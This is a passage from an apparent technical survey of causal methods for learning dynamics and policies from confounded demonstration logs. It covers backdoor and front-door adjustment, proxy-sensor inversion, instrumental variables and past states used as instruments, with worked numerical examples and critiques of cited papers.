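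P(s' | s, do(x)) = Σ over z of P(s' | s, x, z) · P(z | s).

This is the backdoor formula, which *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states in the same form for rewards. The graphical test resembles the one for copying, with s' in place of the reward. However, a policy that copies P(x | z) needs z as an input whenever it acts, while the backdoor formula averages over z and so requires it only in the log.

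If the log in the two-action example includes U, the four success rates in the example's table are observed frequencies. U equals 1 in half of the records, so the formula gives the true values, 0.60 for x = 1 and 0.70 for x = 0.

Weighting each record by 1/P(x | s, z) gives the same figures. Records with x = 1, U = 1 and a good outcome make up 40.5% of the whole log, and those with x = 1, U = 0 and a good outcome make up 1.5%. The expert takes x = 1 with probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0, so the weighted total is 0.405/0.9 + 0.015/0.1 = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

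The formula requires records of every action for every value of z that can occur. In 1,000 demonstrations, the expert takes x = 0 when U = 1 only about 50 times. If the expert never did so, P(good | x = 0, U = 1) could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(good | do(x = 0)) could be anything from 0.30 to 0.80. An expert who responds perfectly to private information therefore provides poor data about the dynamics, even when the log contains that information.

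Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023), in *CAR-DESPOT*, apply the idea to inspection robots. A human crew first surveys the site with the robot, using enough sensors to record everything relevant, and the robot later works alone without some of those sensors. In their toy problem, a robot crosses a grid in which an electromagnet disturbs one cell, affecting both the robot's reflexive choice of action and where it ends up. The designers supply the causal structure, the sensor model and the reward function. The learning step estimates how often the interference occurs and how the robot moves with and without it, and the planner uses P(s' | s, do(x)) when it looks ahead. Cannizzaro and Kunze report that the planner produces better policies overall than the same planner without this correction for confounding. Their survey data came from a simulated model whose structure the learner was given, so the experiment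 does not test whether a real survey would capture every confounder.

### Going through a recorded mediator

If the confounder is missing from the log, a mediator can take its place. A mediator m is a variable through which the action affects the next state, as in x → m → s'. The action might be a command to brake, and m the pressure that the brakes then apply. The front-door formula, which the previous section used for rewards, gives the transition in each state s:

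P(s' | s, do(x)) = Σ over m of P(m | s, x) · Σ over x' of P(s' | s, x', m) · P(x' | s).

The front-door formula combines the effect of the action on the mediator with the effect of the mediator on the next state. No hidden variable affects both x and m, so the recorded frequency P(m | s, x) is the effect of the action on the mediator. There is a non-causal path between m and s', m ← x ↔ s', but conditioning on the recorded action blocks it. The inner sum is therefore a backdoor adjustment for the expert's action x'.

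The two-action example can have a mediator without any change to its four success rates. Let m equal 1 with probability 0.75 after x = 1 and with probability 0.25 after x = 0. When m = 0, the good state follows with probability 0.75 whatever the value of U. When m = 1, it follows with probability 0.95 if U = 1 and 0.15 if U = 0. The log, which lacks U, then contains these frequencies:

| | Good outcomes when m = 1 | Good outcomes when m = 0 |
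|---|---|---|
| Expert took x = 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Expert took x = 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Average, weighted by the expert's action frequencies | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The bottom row is the effect of m, and the formula gives

P(good | do(x = 1)) = 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.60

P(good | do(x = 0)) = 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.70.

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, list the conditions the diagram must satisfy. The mediator must intercept every directed path from the action to the next state. The current state must block all backdoor paths from the action to the mediator, and the state and action together must block those from the mediator to the next state. If the action also affects s' by another route, the formula misses that part of the effect. In the extreme case where m is unrelated to both the action and the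 outcome, the formula returns 0.73 for both actions, which is the expert's overall success rate. The data must also contain every combination of action and mediator. A brake that always responds exactly as commanded would not produce all of these combinations, so the mediator needs some randomness, which must be unrelated to the hidden confounder.

Jing and Nakahira use a mediator to design a safety certificate, a rule that admits an action only if the long-term risk stays within a limit. Let Q(s, k, x) be the probability that the system stays safe for the remaining k steps if it takes x now and follows a fixed reference policy afterwards. The certificate admits x if Q(s, k, x) is at least the average of Q over actions drawn from the reference policy. At least one action always qualifies, because the best action cannot be worse than the average. An admitted action never lowers the expected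 probability of staying safe, so if that probability starts above 1 − ε, it remains there.

All of this depends on computing Q with interventional transitions. Jing and Nakahira assume that the hidden variable depends only on the current state, and they apply the front-door formula to the log. Their formula for the value of the reference policy sums over both m and x'. Their printed formula for Q sums only over m and uses the action being evaluated, x, in place of x'. But Σ over m of P(m | s, x) · P(s' | s, x, m) equals P(s' | s, x), which is still confounded, so the two-action example would again yield 0.84 and 0.62. Restoring the sum over x' corrects the error.

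Their simulation gives the controller an unbiased Q instead of estimating one through a mediator, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A car must obey a varying speed limit on a road whose slipperiness only the human drivers in the log could see. With the certificate, the controller kept the probability of staying within the limit above the required 80% over ten steps, while a standard safety controller that relied on the observed transitions did not. The result shows how much a safety controller benefits from correct dynamics, but not how well those dynamics can be estimated through a mediator.

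### Inverting the errors of a noisy sensor

Many logs contain neither the confounder nor a suitable mediator, but they do contain a proxy for the confounder. Suppose that in the two-action example a sensor reading W agrees with U 90% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the action and the outcome. For each action and next state,

P(s', x, w) = Σ over u of P(w | u) · P(s', x, u).

The left-hand side is on record. The factors P(w | u) form a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Its inverse has rows (1.125, −0.125) and (−0.125, 1.125), so for example

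P(good, x = 1, U = 1) = 1.125 × 0.366 − 0.125 × 0.054 = 0.405.

Doing the same for every row recovers the full joint distribution:

| | Recorded, W = 1 | Recorded, W = 0 | Recovered, U = 1 | Recovered, U = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, good state | 0.366 | 0.054 | 0.405 | 0.015 |
| x = 1, bad state | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| x = 0, good state | 0.063 | 0.247 | 0.040 | 0.270 |
| x = 0, bad state | 0.027 | 0.163 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

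The backdoor formula can be computed from the two right-hand columns alone. For instance, P(good | x = 1, U = 1) is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.045) = 0.9, and the column for U = 1 sums to 0.5. The results are again 0.60 and 0.70.

Adjusting for W as if it were U, without the inversion, still makes the worse action look better, even though the sensor is right nine times out of ten. This adjustment gives 0.75 for x = 1 and 0.65 for x = 0. The expert seldom chose x = 1 when U was 0, so the sensor is wrong in half of the records with x = 1 and W = 0.

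The inversion also requires the correct error rate for the sensor. If an analyst assumes that the sensor is 85% accurate, the recovered value of P(good, x = 1, U = 0) is −0.013, which is clearly wrong because a probability can't be negative. If the analyst assumes 95%, which is five percentage points too high, every entry is positive and nothing in the table reveals the error. The estimates are then 0.70 for x = 1 and 0.67 for x = 0, so the reversal remains.

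For a hidden variable with k values, the general condition is that the matrix P(w | u) has rank k. The reading must therefore have at least k possible values, and no column of the matrix may be a weighted sum of the others. If two hidden values produce the same distribution of readings, they are indistinguishable, however large the log is. For continuous variables, the corresponding condition is called completeness. It requires that if the average of a function g(U) given W = w is zero at every w, then g is the zero function.

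A matrix can meet the rank condition and still be almost useless because its inverse magnifies sampling error. If the sensor is only 55% accurate, the inverse has entries of 5.5 and −4.5. Suppose sampling error moves one percentage point of the log from W = 1 to W = 0 among the records with x = 1 and a good outcome, an ordinary deviation in a sample of 1,000. The recovered 0.405 falls to 0.305, and the estimate of P(good | do(x = 1)) rises from 0.60 to 0.81. With the 90% sensor, the same error moves the estimate to 0.66. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a tenfold magnification takes a hundred times as many records. At 50% accuracy the matrix is singular, and no amount of data helps. Continuous variables often magnify error too, even when completeness holds, because fine detail in the distribution of U barely changes the distribution of W.

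### Sensor-shift

Etesami and Geiger (2020) build a general method on this inversion in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*. They distinguish between the expert's sensors, the sensors that produced the log, and the imitator's sensors. For example, a car may slow down whenever the car in front signals a lane change. In drone footage that doesn't show the indicator lights, the front car seems to change lanes only when the car behind slows down. An imitator that learned this pattern would predict that other cars stay in their lanes as long as it keeps accelerating.

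Let v be the full state, including anything the log misses, and w the logged reading. Etesami and Geiger assume that P(w | v) is known, from calibration tests or the physics of the sensor, and that the environment responds to v and x in the same way for expert and imitator. They need no rewards, but the log must record the outcome without error. If the outcome is the next full state and the log has only a noisy reading of it, the imitator has to invert the sensor errors in that reading too.

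When all variables are discrete, the equation is the one from the two-action example, with v in place of u. If the matrix P(w | v) is square and non-singular, the solution is unique, and dividing P(s', x, v) by P(x, v) gives the transition for each full state. If there are fewer readings than states, many solutions fit. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm then returns the corners of the solution set, and every valid solution is a weighted average of those corners. In the two-action example without a sensor for U, the log determines only the total P(good, x = 1) = 0.42, and the two corners assign all of it to U = 1 or all of it to U = 0.

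For continuous variables, they solve the linear case:

w = Fv + N

s' = Dx + Ev + O,

where N and O are independent noise. The matrix F must be invertible, and both F and the covariance of N must be known. The method is a regression of s' on x and w, except that it subtracts the covariance of N from that of w before solving for D and E.

A small example shows why the subtraction matters. Let v be the severity of a hazard, with variance 1. A driver brakes with force x = v + e, where e is independent of v and has variance 1. The damage is 3v − x, so each unit of braking reduces it by 1. Regressing damage on braking alone gives a coefficient of +0.5, as if braking caused damage. Adding a noisy reading w = v + N to the regression, where N has variance 1, changes the coefficient to 0. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of w gives the correct value, −1.

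Etesami and Geiger also offer an approximation that needs no inversion:

P(s' | v, x) ≈ Σ over w of P(s' | w, x) · P(w | v).

The approximation's error is small if v adds little information about s' once w and x are known. In the two-action example with the 90% sensor, averaging the approximation over U gives 0.75 and 0.65, the same misleading values as adjusting for the raw reading.

One experiment compared the two methods on the highD drone recordings. The task was to predict how a following car's acceleration responds to that of the car in front 1.5 seconds earlier. Sensor errors were simulated by applying a random matrix and Gaussian noise to the real data. The exact method's results varied more from sample to sample, but it did better than the approximation once the samples were long enough. The experiment supplied the true F and noise covariance, which nobody would know exactly for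 a real sensor.

Etesami and Geiger assume that the imitator will see the full state when it uses the recovered dynamics. An imitator that cannot see v can average over it, as the backdoor formula does with z, provided v has the same distribution where the imitator acts. If the imitator has the expert's sensors, a similar matrix equation recovers the expert's policy, which the imitator can follow directly.

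### Two proxies instead of a known error rate

A second proxy can replace knowledge of the sensor's errors. Let W and Z be two readings of U. Given U, the reading W must be independent of the action and of Z, and Z must be independent of the next state once the action is also known. The imitator looks for a function h(w, x) that satisfies

Σ over w of h(w, x) · P(w | z, x) = P(s' | z, x)

for every value of z, and then computes

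P(s' | do(x)) = Σ over w of h(w, x) · P(w).

In a Markov decision process, every term is also conditional on s. The first equation contains only recorded frequencies. If Z is informative enough, any function h that solves the first equation also satisfies Σ over w of h(w, x) · P(w | u) = P(s' | u, x) for each u. Averaging this second equation over the ordinary distribution of U gives the interventional transition probability.

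Suppose both sensors are 90% accurate and err independently, but the imitator doesn't know this. For x = 1, the log shows W = 1 in 89% of the records with Z = 1 and in 50% of those with Z = 0. The good state follows in 89.3% of the first group and 60% of the second. Solving the two equations with unrounded figures gives h(1, 1) = 0.975 and h(0, 1) = 0.225. W equals 1 half of the time, so h averages 0.60. For x = 0, the two values of h are 0.825 and 0.575, which average 0.70. The method fails when either proxy carries too little information about U, or when the sensors tend to err together, for instance because the same fog obscures both.

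Methods that use proxies in this way are called proximal. Most work on reinforcement learning with hidden states has applied them to off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from states, actions and rewards logged under another policy. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, warn that hidden states can cause arbitrarily large errors in this task, and present what they believe is the first off-policy evaluation result for such environments.

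*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to learn a model of the environment, then plans with it. A hidden context affects the expert's actions, the rewards and the transitions, and earlier and current observations serve as the two proxies for it. This works only if the context persists across time steps. If the context is drawn afresh at every step, as in the basic model of this subject, the previous observation contains no information about the current context, and the proxies have to be extra measurements from the same step. The correction for confounding multiplies one inverse matrix per time step, so instability can build up over an episode.

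The method corrects the reward for confounding but not the dynamics. Its transition model weights the contexts by P(context | s, x), so it equals the observed transition. The same algebra could be applied to the next state instead of the reward, but Venkatesh and Malikopoulos don't do this. An imitator whose log contains no rewards therefore can't compute the corrected reward, and its transition model is still confounded.

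The reward correction also has a problem, because it assumes that the matrix linking the previous observation to the full state (the observed state together with the context) is invertible. With two or more contexts, the full state has more possible values than the observation, so the matrix isn't square. The paper's intensive care simulation has four observed levels of severity and two risk profiles, which makes eight full states, so the identification theorem doesn't apply to it. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the corrected policy received about 1.4% more reward than one learned without the correction, and the model's predictions over several steps were closer to the truth. The gain is small and comes from a single designed environment, and the theorem can't explain it.

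### Recorded intentions

An expert's intended action also gives information about what the expert saw. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, add this intention to the state. Their policies choose an action based on the pair (s, i), where i is the intended action. Planning then requires the probability of the next state when the expert intends i and the action taken is x, including when x differs from i. In the two-action example, these probabilities are as follows.

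| | Expert intends 1 | Expert intends 0 | Average over intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state if x is set to 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Good state if x is set to 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Passive demonstrations give only 0.84 and 0.62, because an expert left alone does what they intend. To fill the other two cells, an experimenter has to stop the expert just before the action, record the intention, and then choose the action at random. Bareinboim and colleagues call this counterfactual randomisation. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) studied hidden confounding in repeated one-step choices, and Zhang and Bareinboim later extended the approach to sequences of states.

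The method therefore needs interaction beyond passive demonstrations, with two partial exceptions. The first is a log that records both the intended and the actual action, where something unrelated to the confounder, such as a drug being out of stock, sometimes changed the action. The second is a problem with only two actions, where the missing cells can be computed from the interventional transition if a proxy or mediator has already identified it. That transition averages the cells over the expert's intended actions, and the expert intends each action half of the time, so the cell for intending 0 and doing 1 is (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.84) / 0.5 = 0.36. With three or more actions, the average no longer determines the separate cells.

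Intentions can be useful even when the expert is bad at the task. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a physician who reacts to a patient's mood and finances, which the records omit, and who systematically picks the wrong treatment. Doing the opposite of what the physician intends yields a good health score with probability 0.85 or 0.75, depending on the patient's state. Over 250 episodes, a standard learning algorithm collected a total reward of 13,278. The same algorithm collected 20,335 when it also had the physician's intention as an input, and 20,574 when it started with data from the passive records. But the expert must state an intention every time the policy acts, so the method is better suited to advising physicians than to replacing them.

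### From dynamics to a policy

An imitator that knows the interventional transitions can plan with the standard recursion

V(s) = max over x of [ R(s, x) + γ · Σ over s' of P(s' | s, do(x)) · V(s') ],

where V(s) is the best return obtainable from state s. It starts with any guess for V, applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle, and then chooses the maximising action in each state. The recursion assumes that the confounder is drawn afresh at every step. If it persists, earlier states and actions contain information about it, and s alone no longer determines the chances of what comes next.

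The reward R(s, x) must also be the interventional one, and demonstrations don't contain it. Unless a designer supplies the reward, the imitator has to infer it. The methods differ in how much they help an imitator that isn't given the reward.

| Work | Extra information | Source of the reward | What a log without rewards still yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannizzaro and Kunze | The confounder, recorded during a survey | The designers | The dynamics |
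| Jing and Nakahira | A mediator | None needed, since safety depends only on the state | The dynamics and the safety certificate |
| Etesami and Geiger | Known sensor errors | None needed | The dynamics, or a set of candidates |
| Venkatesh and Malikopoulos | Earlier observations as proxies | The log | Only the observed transitions |
| Zhang and Bareinboim | Intentions, with randomised actions | The log | The dynamics for each state and intention |

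Even with perfect dynamics and the right reward, the resulting policy may do worse than the expert, and by much more than the three points in the two-action example. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the physician picks the right treatment for each combination of mood and finances. When the choice ignores those two variables, both treatments have the same effects on the health score and the patient's next state. According to the probabilities in their tables, the physician achieves a good health score in about 69% of steps in the long run, while every policy based on the recorded state achieves 51%.

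To close the gap with the expert, the imitator needs information about U when it acts. If the imitator in the two-action example could see U, it would choose x = 1 when U = 1 and x = 0 otherwise, and reach the good state 75% of the time, more often than the expert. Following the 90% accurate sensor gives 73%, the same as the expert. Below 75% accuracy, the sensor doesn't help the imitator choose, because x = 0 is the better action whatever the reading. A sensor that is right 60% of the time can therefore be used to recover the true transition probabilities, 0.60 and 0.70, from a large enough log, but the imitator gains nothing by consulting it when acting.

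## Instrumental variables for the transition function

The corrections in the previous section need a log that records the confounder, a proxy for it, or the route by which the action works. An instrument is a recorded variable that is unrelated to the confounder but shifts the expert's action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses an example from airline pricing, where holidays missing from the data can make it look as if higher prices sell more tickets. Fuel costs also move ticket prices but are unrelated to holiday demand, so a drop in sales when expensive fuel raises prices shows the effect of price on sales.

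### Three conditions and a diagram

In a given state s, a recorded variable z is an instrument for the effect of the action x on the next state s' if it meets three conditions:

1. Relevance: z shifts the expert's action.
2. Independence: z is independent of the hidden confounder.
3. Exclusion: z affects s' only through x.

The expert's diagram for one time step has the arrows z → x, s → x, s → s' and x → s', and a two-headed arrow between x and s'. It has no arrow from z to s' and no two-headed arrow between them. The imitator chooses x from s alone, so it needs z in the log but not when it acts.

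Relevance can be tested from the log, but the other two conditions rest on outside knowledge. Exclusion can't be tested by checking whether z still predicts s' once x is known, because z and the confounder both affect x. Conditioning on x therefore makes z and the confounder dependent, so even a perfect instrument will usually still predict s'.

### Two-stage estimation in a linear example

Hold the state fixed and suppose that

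x = z + U

s' = x + U,

where z and U are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising x by one unit raises s' by one unit. Regressing s' on x gives a different answer:

Cov(x, s') / Var(x) = 3/2 = 1.5.

In the log, U averages 1 when x = 2, so s' averages 3. If the imitator sets x to 2, U averages 0, so s' averages 2.

The instrument gives the true effect:

Cov(z, s') / Cov(z, x) = 1/1 = 1.

Two-stage estimation gives the same number and extends to harder problems. The first stage regresses x on z and keeps the predicted action, which here is z. The second stage regresses s' on the predicted action. Because the predicted action does not depend on U, the slope is 1.

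Adjusting for the instrument makes the error worse. Regressing s' on both x and z gives s' = 2x − z, which fits every record perfectly but assigns the action twice its true effect. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a learned transition function is correct.

For an action and an instrument with two values each, Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the corresponding formula, the Wald ratio:

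effect of x = [P(s' | s, z = 1) − P(s' | s, z = 0)] / [P(x = 1 | s, z = 1) − P(x = 1 | s, z = 0)].

The numerator is the instrument's effect on the next state and the denominator its effect on the action.

### The moment restriction for transitions

Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build instruments into a decision process with H steps. In the log, the expert chooses x in the light of the state s, the instrument z and a hidden disturbance e, and the next state is

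s' = F(s, x) + e.

The function F is unknown. The disturbance is Gaussian with mean zero and known variance, and the process draws a fresh e and z at every step. The imitator will face the same equation but will choose x without regard to e.

Because s' − F(s, x) is e, and neither z nor s contains information about e, the transition function satisfies

E[s' − F(s, x) | z, s] = 0.

Under this conditional moment restriction, the errors of the true F average to zero at every combination of state and instrument. They need not average to zero for every action, because the expert took e into account when choosing the action. The argument depends on additivity, which lets us isolate e by subtraction.

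Liao and colleagues condition the restriction on z alone and mention in a remark that they could also condition on s. In their model, conditioning on s is usually necessary. For example, suppose F(s, x) = αs + βx, where s has mean zero. The instrument z is independent of s, so s also has mean zero given z, and the restriction given z alone holds for any α.

Fitting F by least squares would minimise the average of (s' − F(s, x))², which leads back to ordinary regression and its bias. The quantity to minimise is the square of the average error at each z and s. That average is hard to estimate directly when z and s are continuous, so Liao and colleagues use the identity ½m² = max over u of (um − ½u²) to turn the problem into

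min over F, max over u of E[(F(s, x) − s') · u(z, s)] − ½ E[u(z, s)²].

The function u is largest where F's predictions are too high on average. In the linear example, with F = θx and u = ωz, the expression is ω(θ − 1) − ½ω². Maximizing over ω gives ω = θ − 1 and a value of ½(θ − 1)², which is minimized at θ = 1.

For the general case, the algorithm represents F and u as weighted sums of known features. It goes through the records one at a time, adjusting F's weights to lower the expression and u's weights to raise it. It then plans by value iteration, working backwards from the last step and modeling the next state as F(s, x) plus Gaussian noise.

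Their guarantee concerns the shortfall from the best policy that uses only the recorded state. For an expected shortfall of at most ε, the number of records needed is of the order of

H⁴ d / (μ_IV⁴ · μ_B^2.5 · ε²),

where d is the dimension of the state, μ_IV the strength of the instrument, and μ_B a measure of how much the features of the instrument vary. Halving ε quadruples the requirement, and halving μ_IV multiplies it by 16. The theorem assumes that the chosen features can represent F exactly, that the records are independent draws, and that the algorithm starts from suitable initial weights.

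The bound's dependence on instrument strength is probably too pessimistic. If the linear example becomes x = az + U, then μ_IV equals a², so the bound grows as 1/a⁸. The number of records needed for the simple ratio of covariances grows only as 1/a².

### Confounded linear decision processes

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs*, work with discrete states and assume that transitions and rewards are linear in a known list of d features φ(s, x):

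P(s' | s, do(x)) = φ(s, x) · ν(s')

R(s, x) = φ(s, x) · w,

with ν and w unknown. They estimate the return of a given policy π and do not search for the best one. In their model, the confounder affects only the recorded reward, though they say that the method extends to confounded transitions.

Their estimator has two stages. The first takes each value of the instrument and averages φ over the state-action pairs recorded with it. The second regresses the recorded reward on these averages, which gives w. Another regression on the same averages gives a matrix A that describes how the features develop from one step to the next under π. The value of a state is then

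V(s) = φπ(s) · (I − γA)⁻¹ w,

where φπ(s) is the average of φ(s, x) over the actions that π takes in s, and the inverse adds up the discounted rewards of all future steps.

With n records, the error is at most of the order of √(d / (σ²(1 − γ)⁴ n)), where σ measures how much the averaged features vary across instrument values. Quadrupling the number of records halves this bound, while raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100. Lu and colleagues also prove that the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, so analysts can compute confidence intervals.

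The estimator requires σ > 0, which is possible only if the instrument has at least as many values as there are features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the instrument must take at least as many values in each state as there are actions, so a coin flip can work for two actions but not for three.

Lu and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the instrument than they need, requiring z to be independent of the confounder given the state and the action. The linear example violates this assumption, since x and z together determine U. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this assumption and their others together force the confounder to average zero for every pair, so ordinary regression would already be unbiased. The estimate of w needs only the weaker condition that the confounder averages zero at each value of the instrument.

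### When the noise does not add

In the two-action example, with p1 for P(good | do(x = 1)) and p0 for P(good | do(x = 0)), the moment restriction becomes one equation for each value of a two-valued instrument:

P(good | z) = p1 · P(x = 1 | z) + p0 · P(x = 0 | z).

The two equations determine the two unknowns, but they are valid only if the action changes the chance of the good state by the same amount for every value of U. This condition fails in the example, where choosing x = 1 instead of x = 0 raises that chance by 0.1 when U = 1 and lowers it by 0.3 when U = 0.

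Suppose z is a fair coin. In the cases it influences, heads raises the expert's original probability of taking x = 1 by 0.1, and tails lowers it by 0.1. The rest of the log is unchanged. The estimates depend on which cases the coin influences.

| Cases in which the coin influences the expert | Estimate of p1 | Estimate of p0 | Estimated effect of x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
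| Only those with U = 1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | +0.10 |
| Only those with U = 0 | 0.58 | 0.88 | −0.30 |
| True values | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The coin meets all three conditions in every row, and the figures have no sampling error. The method estimates the average effect among the cases whose action the coin changes. When those cases resemble the whole population, as in the first row, the estimated effect is correct, but both probabilities are still eight points too high. This error doesn't affect a single choice between the two actions, but in a longer task a planner would overrate this state and might steer towards it. In the second row, the imitator picks the wrong action.

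Liao and colleagues acknowledge that without additive noise, the conditions on an instrument do not determine the effect of the action, because different transition functions can produce the same data. If the assumption of additive noise is not justified, an imitator can only narrow the effect to a range of possible values.

### The neonatal intensive care example

The main example in Liao and colleagues is where mothers should give birth. Some hospitals have high-level neonatal intensive care units and others have low-level ones. Mothers choose partly for reasons missing from the records, and physicians advise them using unrecorded information. If high-risk pregnancies go to the better-equipped hospitals, those hospitals can look worse than they are.

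The instrument is differential travel time, which is how much longer it takes to reach the nearest high-level unit than the nearest low-level one. Mothers who live close to a high-level unit are more likely to use it. The dataset has about 180,000 records from Pennsylvania between 1995 and 2009, covering mothers who had exactly two births and moved before the second. The state is the clinical outcome of the previous stage, and the policy to be learned would use it to assign each mother to a type of hospital.

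Exclusion requires that travel time affect the infant only through the type of hospital. A long journey during an emergency could harm the infant directly. Mothers who live far from a high-level unit would then have worse outcomes because of both the journey and the lower level of care, but the method would attribute the whole difference to the level of care. It would therefore overstate the benefit of high-level units, and decisions based on the estimate might lead more mothers to make harmful journeys.

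Independence could fail too. High-level units tend to be in cities, and families in remote areas may differ in income, diet or prenatal care. A mother's underlying health also lasts from one birth to the next, whereas the model draws a new confounder each time. Among mothers with the same first outcome, those who lived far from a high-level unit may be healthier than those who lived near one, because they achieved that outcome with less medical care. If families tend to move to areas similar to the ones they left, the second travel time is then related to the mother's health.

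Liao and colleagues suggest another instrument from medicine, which is how readily a physician prescribes vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to patients with sepsis. This preference affects the dose and is unlikely to affect the patient in other ways. The instrument would be invalid if physicians who favour vasopressors also managed the rest of the treatment differently.

### Weak instruments

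An instrument is weak if it barely moves the action. In the linear example with x = az + U, the estimate from a finite sample is approximately

1 + c / (a + c),

where c is the chance covariance between z and U. In 1,000 records, c is typically about 0.03 in either direction. With a = 1, the estimate lies between roughly 0.97 and 1.03. With a = 0.05, a c of 0.03 gives 1.38 and a c of −0.03 gives −0.5, which has the wrong sign. If a is zero, then s' = 2x in every record and the estimate is always 2, the same confounded value that regression gives.

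A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from violations of exclusion, and more data will not remove that bias. If z has a small direct effect b on the next state, so that s' = x + bz + U, the estimate approaches 1 + b/a. With b = 0.2, this limit is 1.2 for a strong instrument (a = 1) and 2 for a weak one (a = 0.2), which is as far off as plain regression on the same data.

An instrument has little influence on experts who closely follow their private information. Liao and colleagues therefore advise practitioners in healthcare to choose an instrument based on their knowledge of how treatment decisions are made.

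### Full distributions and missing rewards

The moment restriction determines only the average next state. Planning generally needs the whole distribution, since a treatment that leaves a patient's blood pressure at a safe level on average may still let it fall dangerously low in some cases. Liao and colleagues therefore assume Gaussian noise with a known variance.

If the noise is additive, we can instead estimate its distribution from the log. Once F is known, s' − F(s, x) gives the disturbance in each record, and these values together show its distribution. In the original linear example, s' − x is U, which has variance 1. The residuals from ordinary regression have a variance of only 0.5, so regression understates the randomness as well as overstating the effect.

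*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) also fills this gap with Gaussian noise of known variance, and extends the method to an imitator that will act in a different environment from the one in the log. The paper's example is an influenza policy for one region, learned from data on the same strain elsewhere and on related strains in that region. The first dataset contains an instrument and yields the average next state for each s, x and w, where w is another recorded variable that affects the outcome. The second dataset gives the distribution of w in the target region, and averaging over that distribution gives the transition there. To account for statistical uncertainty, the planner then chooses the policy with the best worst case among the models that fit the data.

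Their moment restriction conditions on s and z but not on w, which causes the same problem as leaving out the state. An instrument that shifts only the action contains no information about w, so it cannot identify how the outcome depends on w. Their completeness assumption, which requires the restriction to have a single solution, then fails. Under their other assumptions, adding w to the conditioning variables fixes this.

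None of these methods recovers a reward function from demonstrations that contain no rewards. Liao and colleagues assume the reward function is known. Lu and colleagues need recorded rewards to estimate w, and Liao, Ren and Yang need them for an additional moment restriction that replaces s' with the reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies tasks without a fixed end and assumes the instrument affects transitions and rewards only through the action.

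The restriction for transitions involves only s, x, z and s', so it applies to demonstrations that record an instrument but no rewards. The reward must then come from another source, as with the methods in the previous section. Shao warns that real data may not satisfy the assumptions behind instruments, and in that case learns how the expert chose instead.

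## Past states as instruments for the expert's policy

Demonstration logs rarely include a separate instrument, such as travel time or fuel costs, but they always include earlier states. An earlier state can serve as an instrument when the hidden variable is noise in the expert's actions that persists for only a known number of steps. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to recover the expert's policy, meaning the actions the expert intended, but does not estimate the dynamics.

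### How persistent noise biases a clone

Suppose a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. The log contains the craft's position and its actual sideways movement, which combines the pilot's correction with the push of the wind. A lasting gust pushes the craft left and is still blowing during the next recorded movement. In the data, being on the left therefore correlates with moving further left, so a policy cloned from the data learns to drift.

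Swamy and colleagues call this kind of disturbance temporally correlated noise. Their other examples include a second illness that alters treatment decisions and assistance software that changes a user's commands to a machine.

A linear version shows the size of the error. Let s_t be the craft's distance to the left of the line and x_t its recorded movement to the left:

x_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_(t−1)

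s_(t+1) = s_t + x_t.

The pilot intends to halve the distance at every step. The gusts u are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each affects two consecutive movements. The position s_t already contains u_(t−1), because that gust also affected the previous movement. The covariance between s_t and the noise in x_t is therefore 1. The position has a long-run variance of 4, so regressing x_t on s_t gives a slope of

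−0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25.

The clone corrects half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, its position has a variance of 8, compared with 4 in the flights it learned from, so it strays further from the line.

### The previous position as an instrument

The position s_(t−1) predates both u_(t−1) and u_t, so it is independent of the noise in x_t. Taking covariances with s_(t−1) removes that noise:

Cov(s_(t−1), x_t) = −0.5 · Cov(s_(t−1), s_t).

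The two covariances are −1.5 and 3, and their ratio is −0.5, the coefficient in the pilot's true rule. The previous position meets the usual conditions for an instrument because it predicts the current position, is independent of later gusts, and affects the pilot's choice only through the current position.

Past states can serve as instruments partly because future wind cannot affect the craft's past states. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, remarks that economists often argue at length for an instrument, whereas here the order of time provides one automatically. The method still has to assume how long a gust lasts and that the pilot ignores old positions.

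It also assumes that the noise adds to the intended action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this assumes more about the confounder than related approaches do. The assumption lets the imitator recover the policy in cases where no set of observations satisfies the π-backdoor criterion.

For policies that are not linear, Swamy and colleagues replace the ratio with a conditional moment restriction, as Liao and colleagues did for transitions. Cloning minimises the average of (x_t − π(s_t))². The instrumental version minimises the average of

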